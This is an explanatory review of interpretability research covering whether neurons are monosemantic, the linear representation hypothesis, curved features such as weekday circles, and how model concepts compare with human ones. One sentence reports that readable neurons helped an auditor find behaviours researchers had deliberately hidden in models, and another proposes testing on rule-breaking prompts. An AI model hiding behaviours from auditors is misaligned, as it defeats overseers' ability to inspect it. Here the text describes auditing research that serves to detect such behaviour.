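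Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition. In this account, during training a neuron comes to respond to things related to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would call it polysemantic, but each step in its history makes sense. If most mixtures arise this way, researchers can learn something from which features share a neuron. Under the strongest form of superposition, they would learn almost nothing from this, because the network could have packed its features in many other ways that worked about as well.

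### Ninety percent of poles

Newer claims concern language models. In most current models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the two sides can respond to different things, so Cammarata counts them separately and calls them poles. From preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Results were similar for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

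The models, the tools and the standard for calling a neuron interpretable all changed in the three years between the 1.7 percent and 90 percent results, so the increase does not mean that neurons became fifty times more interpretable.

The essay presents a working hypothesis, and most of the measurements came out on November 10 in a companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) list three ways in which neurons could have been too hard to interpret. Single neurons might rarely play an identifiable part in the computation. Each might respond strongly to inputs so varied that no short description covers them. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict anything. The researchers tested all three possibilities on the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

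When researchers removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations at each step, the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. A loss of 2, for instance, would rise to 2.058, and the probability the model typically gives the correct token would fall from 13.5 to 12.8 percent. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme activations, roughly the top 3 percent and the bottom 3 percent.

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each strong activation and which later neurons use it, then grouped the activations that involve similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons have only one mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. Others have a few, such as a neuron with a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

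The third test is the most demanding. AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each, and Tigges and colleagues gave the descriptions to another model, the judge. Using only a description, the judge could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. It also predicted the neuron's activation on each token. Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and for strong activations, substituting the judge's guesses repaired 73 percent of the damage that any such substitute could repair. The descriptions could also be used to write new texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

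Shone and Dunlap came to a similar view by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. Their main example is the neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and an evangelist. Most earlier studies relied on automated descriptions of the texts that activate a neuron, and such a description of this neuron does not mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though its output is simple. They read the outputs with the Jacobian lens, which translates a vector into the words it makes the model more likely to say. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. An output vector also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

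In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that one can describe a language model's computation as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders, without training a second network.

### What counts as one thing?

A description that a researcher fits to a neuron after seeing what activates it is weak evidence, because any two objects have something in common and a clever observer can usually find it. Cats' faces and car fronts both have a V shape, but they also both have two shiny round things side by side, and a researcher who had settled on eyes and headlights would have found that convincing too. The evidence is stronger when the description predicts something new. A fireboat's jets have nothing to do with cats or cars, so their effect on the neuron supports the V description. The texts that Tigges and colleagues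 wrote to fit a description are better evidence still, because a wrong description would not have produced record activations.

Even when a neuron is described accurately, whether it has one job or two is partly a matter of choice. Cammarata mentions closely related idioms in two languages, which an auditor could count as one job or two, and warns against taking the 90 percent too literally. Mistaken descriptions can also make a neuron seem to have more jobs than it does. The team's tool at first listed several unrelated jobs for a neuron that detects the Titanic. Many of them turned out to be cases in which the next word was going to be "boat", which the tool had missed because it used only the preceding text.

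Tigges and colleagues try to get around the problem by counting a neuron's circuits instead of its meanings. Two activations belong together if the same earlier neurons drive them and the same later neurons use them, however a person interprets the texts. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic even by this standard. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead treats the texts that activate a neuron as a mixture of one or more groups. It looks for the description that best fits each group and revises the wording according to how the neuron responds, so a neuron with three meanings gets three descriptions.

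The choice of standard matters a good deal when asking how models relate to human concepts. We can understand how a neuron came to respond to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", and Cammarata would count it as clean. But no one has a word for what it detects, so it may be a feature of the model without being a concept that people use. The same is true of the "John" neuron, which groups a piece of software with a saint because their names share a spelling.

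High success rates can also mislead because, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many interpretability methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights that have never learned anything. This includes some methods that intervene on the network. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and used the standard analysis of the time to find regions that appeared to respond to human emotions. An auditor who can make sense of 90 percent of the neurons in a trained model should therefore check how many seem to make sense in an untrained one. This problem is less serious for the tests by Tigges and colleagues than for a rater's impression, because Tigges and colleagues also analyzed random directions for comparison, and because a description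 of a meaningless unit should not help to restore a model's predictions.

### The weak activations

Both the essay and the companion paper rely on strong activations, and neurons match single concepts less neatly when they activate weakly. Cammarata says that weak activations are mostly responses to related things. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around Trump, and the Titanic neuron to other voyages and steam engines. If auditors looked only at strong activations, Cammarata's figure for neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures would rise to about 97 percent, though this estimate comes from small samples.

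The figure of 92.2 percent suggests that the model barely uses its weak activations, in which case ignoring them is reasonable. But the figure comes from one model with an unusual structure, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward block consists of many small blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. A shared expert also runs on every token. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left the shared expert unchanged.

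inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted again with the shared expert included, and found that the same rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons. A better rule, which ranks all of the neurons together, needs 12 percent for the same rise in loss. That is still a small share. The more interesting result came from repeating the test on 23 open models, 17 of them with no experts at all. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But they have so many more neurons that the number they need for each token goes up.

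| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The "sparse" set of neurons behind one token from the largest Gemma model still numbers in the hundreds of thousands. At ten seconds per description, a person would need 33 days without sleep to read about them all. AI agents read faster, and explaining a particular answer should take fewer neurons than preserving the model's full set of predictions for the next word.

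inneratom-ai also suspects that the router deserves some of the credit for tidy neurons. If the router sends an expert mostly legal text, say, the neurons in that expert will look specialised whatever they do. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective on the tokens that the router sent them, but they looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm did the sorting. Whether this applies to the Goodfire model is unclear, since its router pays much less attention to which token it is handling.

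### Which texts?

A description can reach 95 percent accuracy against random text without being exact. Most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado, so even "American places" would be enough to pick out the passages that activate a Colorado neuron. Telling Colorado from Utah would be a much better test of whether the description is exact. The 73 percent figure is more informative, because predictions based on a vague description would place activation on the wrong tokens.

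testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a broader objection. People want to look inside models largely because models may do something unexpected in an unfamiliar situation, and a description that holds for ordinary text may fail there. The post proposes trying the neuron descriptions on invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish, on rare tokens that are known to make models misbehave, on the system prompts and "constitutions" that developers use to shape a model's character, and on prompts that try to break its rules. It also suggests a simple bar for any explanation, which is that it should say more about what the model will do than a reader could guess from the prompt. A neuron labelled "Titanic" that fires on a question about the Titanic does not clear it.

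### Odd mixtures that models share

In *Signal in the Noise* (ICLR 2026), Gong, Lai and colleagues found that largely the same pairs of unrelated features interfere in models with different architectures and training. They looked for pairs of sparse-autoencoder features whose meanings are far apart but whose directions interfere strongly inside the model. In one demonstration, they steer a model along a "Beethoven" direction on a sentence about a brother who has tried a new recipe, to see how its next word changes. The shared pairings are evidence against the idea that networks pack unrelated features together just because they happen to fit, since networks that start from different random values should then pack them differently.

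This counts against the idea that superposition is arbitrary, and to that extent it agrees with Cammarata. It fits less well with the claim that the mixtures make sense, because Gong and colleagues describe the associations as stable but not yet fully intelligible. When they showed models their own odd pairs, the models usually failed to identify the connection. Perhaps there is a reason for the pairs that people have not yet noticed, as with the V shape.

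The toy model allows for another explanation. Two features interfere only when both are active, so overlap does the least harm between features that rarely occur together, and models trained on similar text will have the same such pairs. But there must be an enormous number of these pairs, so this alone would not explain why different models overlap the same ones. The finding also concerns directions that a second network extracted from the activations, so it does not show that single neurons mix Beethoven with cooking.

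### From readable neurons to behaviour

高 quotes an OpenAI researcher who called the October essay an important moment in the history of science. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article on the dispute, reports three less enthusiastic reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field.

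Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be about right because they measure different things, just as a person may know every word in a contract and still have no idea who will win the lawsuit. Cammarata concedes that some readers have taken the claims too far, and that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Changing neurons can make a model get a fact wrong, but Shone and Dunlap found that this usually requires changing many of them. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so the fact is spread across many neurons that people can still interpret. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also reports that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. Neither result shows that anyone can follow a long chain of reasoning, or a plan, neuron by neuron.

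Superposition would remain in the model even if each neuron stood for one concept. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained transformer with little spare capacity probably compresses features in the residual stream but not in its neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much noise and the stream needs the compression far more. In Mistral 7B, for example, about 459,000 neurons across 32 layers all write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 neurons per dimension, so most of their output vectors would have to overlap even if every neuron had one clear meaning.

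## Is a concept always a single direction?

Features probably overlap in the residual stream, so researchers look for directions there, and they expect to find them because of the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used that phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers justify a method by assuming the hypothesis rather than testing it.

### A weak claim and a strong one

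Lee and colleagues distinguish two versions of the hypothesis, a distinction that goes back to a 2024 essay. The weak version is that models represent some features as directions. It predicts that, for at least some properties, a probe can read the property from the activation and adding the matching vector will change the model's output. There is plenty of evidence for this version, but it is hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the features the claim covers.

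The strong version is that every feature the model uses is a direction. Researchers usually add that an activation is nothing but a sum of these directions:

h = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

Each f is a fixed vector, and each c is the strength of that feature, which is zero for most features on most inputs. If this account is right, the directions and their strengths describe an activation completely. A single feature that can't be described as one direction with a strength would refute it.

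A linear probe can fail to find a direction because it tests for the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues describe a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear probe for whether a square held a black or a white disc was right only 62 to 75 percent of the time. When researchers instead probed for whether the disc belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99 percent. A black disc belongs to that player on some turns and to the opponent on others, so a direction that represents "mine" can't also represent "black".

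"Linear" is ambiguous too. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that a linear feature can have more than one dimension. The standard example is the day of the week, which might take two coordinates to describe, though a model could still read each with an ordinary dot product.

### Seven days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and grouped similar learned directions. One group covered the days of the week. When they plotted the activations that this group accounts for, the days lay around a circle in calendar order, as the months did in a similar plot.

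A circle is a simple example of a manifold, a shape that looks straight or flat from close up. One number, the angle, gives a position on the circle, but the circle needs two dimensions to sit in. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, an ideal weekday circle puts day d at (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)):

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
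| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first coordinate alone can't separate Tuesday from Sunday. A straight line from Monday to Sunday would separate all seven days, but it would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends even though they are consecutive. On the circle, every day is the same distance from the next.

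Adding a day rotates the point by 51.4 degrees. To add three days to Saturday, we rotate its point, (−0.22, −0.97), by 154.3 degrees, which gives (0.62, 0.78), the point for Tuesday. The calculation needs no special rule for passing the end of the week.

To find out whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 weekday questions right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers then moved the activation at the word "Monday" to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average value. In early layers, this shifted the models' answers towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. When they tried points across the disc, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

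So these models do read the day from a two-dimensional plane. But the circle alone isn't enough to do the sum. GPT-2 also has it, and got 8 questions right, about as many as guessing would give.

### Adding in base ten

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions with ordinary addition rather than by rotating around a circle of weekdays or months. When asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

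They showed this by moving part of an activation from one prompt to another at layer 18, where the model does the addition. Moving that part from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Moving it from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model answer 14, or occasionally 114. Transfers in this second direction gave the predicted number more than 60 percent of the time and never produced a month. The model had often computed the right sum even when it then named the wrong month.

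The same 28 neurons do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They use circles for numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than circles for months or weekdays. A circle with a period of 10 represents a number's last digit, and one with a period of 2 represents whether it is even. The circle for the answer's month or weekday appears only several layers after the model has computed the sum. The experiments by Engels and colleagues are compatible with this because they changed the day that went into the calculation, not the calculation itself.

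### A ring or seven spokes?

If the days lie on a circle, the points between two days may also mean something, such as late on Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found some support for this. The words "very early" shifted a day's activation towards the day before, and "very late" shifted it towards the day after.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activation for "Wednesday" halfway towards a neighbouring day. This changed the predicted hour by about a minute. An equally large push along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one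 to two hours.

Sentences that are uncertain about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", also leave the gaps between days empty. The activation stays at the angle of one day but moves towards the centre. When the two days were equally likely, it was 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre than when the sentence was definite. Distance from the centre represents something like confidence in the day given by the angle.

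When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation steadily around the circle, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly between days. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had reported smooth changes, but it intervened close to the output, where few layers remain to sharpen the difference. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They caution that separate states are unsurprising for weekdays, and that a continuous property such as colour might behave differently.

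Seven spokes are easier to reconcile with the strong hypothesis than a ring is, because each spoke could be an ordinary direction with a varying strength. But the calendar order would still need explaining, since there is no reason for Tuesday to lie between Monday and Wednesday if features are packed in wherever they fit. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that a perfect list of features would therefore leave out their positions relative to one another, which the model may need.

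### How Claude counts characters

A character count can take many more values than a day of the week. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute how many characters are already on the line, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit.

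Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, and the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95 percent of its variation. A linear probe on an early layer still accounts for 98.5 percent of the variance in the count, so by the usual standard the model has a direction for line length. A probe can succeed on such a curve for the same reason that a ruler held beside a coiled spring shows roughly how far along the spring a point is.

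A curve has advantages over a straight line here. Attention compares vectors by dot products, and if the model stored each count as a multiple of one vector, the dot product would multiply the counts. A line of text with 40 of its 50 characters filled would score 40 × 50 = 2,000, while one with 80 of 150 filled would score 12,000, even though it has 70 characters left rather than 10. On a circle, the dot product of two points depends on the angle between them, so it can show that two counts are close. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate one count's curve to line up with the other's at a particular offset. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain.

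Two interventions show that the model uses the curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace that contains it hurt the model's predictions mostly when the next token was a line break. In a more precise test, the current line held 42 of a possible 50 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit. Replacing only the part of the activation in those six dimensions with the average for a different character count changed whether the model broke the line.

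The curve can also be described with separate features. Gurnee and colleagues found ten, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Two are usually active at once, and their relative strengths give the position between them. An activation can therefore still be a sum of directions. However, the ten features make sense only as an ordered family, and someone who studied them one at a time would miss the simpler fact that the model represents one number.

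### The elephant counted twice

Even if every feature is one-dimensional and can be read along a direction, the activation need not be the sum of those features. Researchers have debated an example in which a model represents a thousand animals in fifty dimensions, where each dimension stands for an attribute such as size or furriness. A smaller version with four animals and four attributes is enough to show the problem.

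| | large | grey | tame | furry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| elephant | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| mouse | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| brown bear | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Irish wolfhound | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each row has length 1, and the dot product of any two rows is 0. The elephant row is therefore a perfect "elephant" direction, which gives 1 for an elephant and 0 for the other three animals. The columns are directions too, so "large" gives 0.5 for an elephant and −0.5 for a mouse.

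Suppose the model is processing the word "elephant". One researcher can write the activation as 1 × elephant, and another can write it as 0.5 × large + 0.5 × grey − 0.5 × tame − 0.5 × furry. Both are correct. But a third researcher, who finds all five directions with probes and adds up the five components, gets a vector twice as long as the real one, because the elephant component already includes the other four.

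Halving every strength fixes the total, but then the list gives "large" a strength of 0.25, while the parts of the model that use size read 0.5. Leaving out the animals or the attributes doesn't work well either, because some simple calculation will then look complicated. Without the animals, a part of the model that recalls facts about elephants depends on fifty attributes instead of one animal direction. Without the attributes, a part that judges whether something fits through a door depends on a thousand animals instead of one attribute.

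Critics of the example replied that if an elephant is only its attributes, then the attributes are the real features, and the model has no separate representation of an elephant. It couldn't distinguish a small, pink, furry elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. Defenders answered that the elephant direction is still special if later parts of the model respond to exactly that combination. The example is hypothetical, and nobody has established how often real models work this way, but it shows that being able to read a feature from an activation doesn't prove that the feature is one of the parts that make up the activation.

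Even the phrase "the direction for elephants" may refer to two different vectors, one that the model uses to write the feature and one that it uses to read it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the two can be almost perpendicular. For example, a model could write a feature by adding (0.1, 1) and read it with (10, 0). The dot product of these vectors is exactly 1, although their cosine similarity is only 0.10. If both vectors had lengths close to 1, a dot product of 1 would require them to point in nearly the same direction.

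### Directions without names

Even if the strong hypothesis is true, people might be unable to name most of the directions. Programs contain many variables that have a clear function but no meaning outside the program, such as a counter for how many times to repeat a step. A model might represent such a counter with its own direction. Someone who collected the texts that activate this direction might find recipes, legal contracts and chess games with nothing in common, because the counter makes sense only as part of the calculation that uses it.

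A model may also encode knowledge that none of its features represents. A chess network could move knights correctly using many small heuristics spread across its parameters, without any activation that represents the rule. A complete list of its features would then omit the rule, even though the network follows it.

### Toasters and penguins

Researchers can also find geometry that looks meaningful but isn't. Two 2024 papers by Park and colleagues reported that concepts in a hierarchy are arranged in a regular pattern. In Gemma-2B, the step from "animal" to "mammal" was perpendicular to the direction for "animal", and categories such as mammals, birds and fish formed the corners of a simplex, which generalizes the triangle and the triangular pyramid to any number of dimensions.

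*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reran the same code on made-up categories of unrelated words, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These categories gave the same right angles and simplices. The directions for joy and sadness were also perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Even untrained vectors produced the pattern.

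The cause is mostly a preparatory step called whitening, which stretches and turns the space so that the token vectors spread equally in every direction. With as many dimensions as tokens, whitening makes all the token vectors perpendicular, so any hierarchy passes the test. For example, if "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus" have perpendicular vectors, the average of all four is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and the average of the first two is (½, ½, 0, 0). The step from the larger group to the smaller is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), and its dot product with the larger group's average is 0. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, but random vectors in thousands of dimensions are still nearly perpendicular.

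The criticism concerns this test and doesn't mean that models ignore hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses how often words appear near each other to predict that the main directions of variation will split a category into broad groups first and finer ones later. It finds this pattern in simple word vectors and in language models, and argues that exactly perpendicular directions aren't necessary.

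The weekday circle is also stronger evidence than the right angles were. Seven points can go round a circle in 360 orders, ignoring the starting point and direction of travel, so calendar order is unlikely to be luck. Searching many planes for a circle makes a chance match more likely, but Gupta and colleagues fitted the ring by finding the shortest route through the seven averages in the full space, and they recovered the calendar order every time.

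### What length carries

The hypothesis that features are directions does not specify what the length of an activation represents. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) trained small recurrent networks, an older design, to memorise a sequence and repeat it. The smallest networks stored the tokens at different scales within the same space, much as the digits in 372 represent hundreds, tens and ones. No direction corresponds to a single token, so this is a clear counterexample to the strong hypothesis. Larger networks stored the tokens in separate subspaces, as the hypothesis predicts.

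The transformer architecture favours representing concepts as directions, because the normalisation step makes the length of the whole vector almost irrelevant to the next block. Length can still matter later, since the same addition turns a long vector less than a short one. Adding (0, 1) turns (1, 0) by 45 degrees, but turns (10, 0) by only about 6.

In most experiments, concepts are found in the direction of the whole activation rather than its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) trained probes on activations scaled to length 1 and lost almost no accuracy, while probes that saw only the length did little better than guessing. Length may depend more on what the model is doing than on what the text is about. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) found that activations in Qwen3 models grow longer during reasoning, though its mathematical argument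 assumes that reasoning adds a large extra component, which is close to assuming the result.

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) compared the effects of changing an activation's direction and changing its magnitude. They rotated or rescaled activations in Pythia-410M, which typically had lengths of 15 to 25, so that both changes moved them the same distance. At a distance of 1, rotation raised the loss by 0.37 and rescaling by 0.009. But rescaling did more damage to grammar. At a distance of 5, it cut the model's accuracy at preferring "The dogs run" to "The dogs runs" from 89.5 to 69.1 percent, while rotation cut it only to 87.9.

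The rotations were in random directions, so they may have mostly missed whatever the model uses to track singular and plural, whereas rescaling changes everything in the vector. The pattern also differed in models with RMSNorm, the normalization step used in Llama and most other recent models. It is too early to say that a vector's length carries grammatical information in general.

How much two features interfere depends on how often and how strongly they are active together, as well as on the angle between them. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) defines interference as the dot product of the features' directions, times the fraction of inputs on which both are active, times the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Two features with a dot product of 0.5 that are active together on 1 percent of inputs, with an average product of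 4, have an interference of 0.02. If the dot product is 0.1 and they are active together on 20 percent of inputs, with the same average product, the interference is 0.08. The sign also matters, because overlapping features can reinforce each other.

### What directions are still good for

Few of these findings count against the weak hypothesis. Lee and colleagues list studies that found directions for sentiment, political leaning, refusal, sycophancy, and the latitude and longitude of places, in models from several developers. Many of these directions also work for steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformers, but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some features and that strengthening them steadily increases their effect over a useful range. Barez and colleagues likewise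 treat linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

Defenders of the single-direction view can also explain some of the curves. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that circles and other shapes can arise when a model adds up ordinary directions whose overlaps reflect which things occur together in the data. On this view, the weekday circle may reflect how people write about weekdays rather than a mechanism for calculating. The paper allows for exceptions, such as directions that store the value of a sine or a coordinate. Even when a feature is curved, linear methods can still capture it approximately, as they did with the line-length curve, which fits into six dimensions out of thousands.

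Nobody can yet say when to expect a concept to be a single direction. The main mathematical arguments that training favours directions apply only to a model's last layer, but experiments find the clearest directions in the middle layers and the curved exceptions most often at the end. How often texts mention two things together may be part of the explanation. In work that Lee and colleagues review, a single linear map took countries to their capitals, which texts often mention together, but no such map took companies to their chief executives, although models had learned both kinds of fact well.

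## Do models divide the world the way people do?

A model can represent a familiar concept in a format that nobody can read at a glance. In the table of dog and wolf, turning the axes by 45 degrees made pet-ness hard to read, and turning them back made it readable again. The circle of weekdays is a similar case. A different problem arises if a model uses a category for which people have no concept. Changing the coordinates won't help then, because someone who finds the right direction still won't recognise what it represents.

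Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, picture human and machine concepts as two overlapping regions. Their example from outside the human region comes from the 2016 Go match in which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished top players. Some general pattern on the board may have prompted the move, but people have yet to work out what it was. Hewitt and colleagues also expect a closer look to reveal differences between the concepts in the overlap, such as between a model's notion of good code and a programmer's.

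### Kind and cruel

Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate words on scales between two opposites, such as soft and hard or kind and cruel. Ratings on different scales are correlated, so people who call something soft also tend to call it kind. Three dimensions therefore summarise dozens of scales fairly well: roughly how good, how strong and how active a thing seems.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same pattern in Google's Gemma 3 models. They used 301 words and 28 scales from a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words. For each scale, they used ten pairs of opposites to find a direction in the model's embedding table, with the same standard method that gives a danger direction. A word's score on a scale is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that scale's direction.

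The model's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale, so they account for 9 to 49 percent of the variation in the ratings (the square of the correlation). Some of the remaining variation must be noise in the ratings, since only about 24 people rated each word on each scale.

People and models matched more closely in how the scales relate to each other than on the scales themselves. Kozlowski and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of scales correlates among people and in Gemma-3-12B, and the two sets of values correlated at 0.82. Three dimensions captured 40 to 55 percent of the variance in the models' scores, compared with the roughly 11 percent they would capture if the 28 scales were unrelated. The main dimension ran from bad to good for both people and models. The next differed somewhat, separating "lazy" and "soft" from "sword" and "army"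 in the survey, and "plain" and "slow" from "spicy" and "fiery" in Gemma.

The scales all measure broad impressions. A scale for something more specific, such as the number of legs, would not fit into the same three dimensions, so this result doesn't show that three numbers capture most of what a word means to a model.

Steering a word along one scale also moves it along the scales that overlap with it. Suppose the beautiful–ugly direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with kind–cruel, and a researcher moves the embedding of "winter" a distance of 0.35 towards "beautiful". The embedding also moves 0.35 × 0.3, or about 0.1, towards "kind" on the kind–cruel scale. This unintended shift would be only 0.007 if the cosine similarity were 0.02.

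Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether such side effects change the model's answers. They prompted Gemma to choose which of two opposites was more associated with each word, then moved the word's embedding along a different scale and repeated the prompt. The side effects grew in proportion to the cosine similarity between the directions of the two scales. For the most closely aligned pairs of scales in the smallest model, the average shift in probability was about 10 percentage points.

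Developers can reduce these side effects by whitening the embeddings, the same preparatory step that made "toaster" and "penguin" look like a neat hierarchy. But whitening also lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about a fifth. Some of the overlap therefore reflects how people think about kindness and beauty, and a developer who removes it will get a direction that has fewer side effects but matches the human concept less well. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 showed similar but weaker patterns. These results are all for embeddings, before any layer has processed the word in context.

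### Robins and penguins

Models that agree with people on scales may still sort things into different categories. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested this using three classic psychology experiments from the 1970s, in which people rated how typical each of 1,049 items was of its category, across 34 categories. For example, a robin is a typical bird and a dress is typical clothing, while a bandaid barely counts as clothing.

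Shani and colleagues took the vectors for these items from more than 40 open models and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort them into as many groups as people use. They then scored how well the groups matched people's, with about 0 for a random sorting and 1 for a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.45 on their embeddings and about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT, an older Google model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word vectors from the 2010s did about as well as recent chat models, so a system evidently doesn't need to be large or especially skilled with language to learn that chairs go with tables.

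The match was much worse within categories. The researchers measured how typical each bird is for a model by the cosine similarity between the embedding of its name, such as "robin", and the embedding of "bird". The correlation with people's ratings was below 0.15 for most of the models that generate text, and 0.38 for BERT.

This difference may lie in how the models represent typicality rather than in their concepts. The cosine similarity between "robin" and "bird" depends on everything that distinguishes the two tokens, which could include spelling, frequency and grammar as well as typicality. Kozlowski and colleagues got much higher correlations, although for different properties, when they measured the embeddings of similar models along a direction constructed for the property being tested. A chatbot can presumably also identify a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, and if so,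 the model must contain that information somewhere. A fairer test would look for a typicality direction in the middle layers as well as the embeddings.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models and people make categories for different purposes. They score any way of sorting items X into categories C with

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of an item from the centre of its category)

where a lower score is better, and β, which they set to 1, is the weight of the second term. The first term is the number of bits that a category gives about which item it contains. For example, with eight animals in a single group it is 0, because knowing the group tells us nothing. With two groups of four it is 1 bit, and with eight groups of one it is 3 bits. The second term works the other way, since a single large group is spread out and a group of one has no spread at all.

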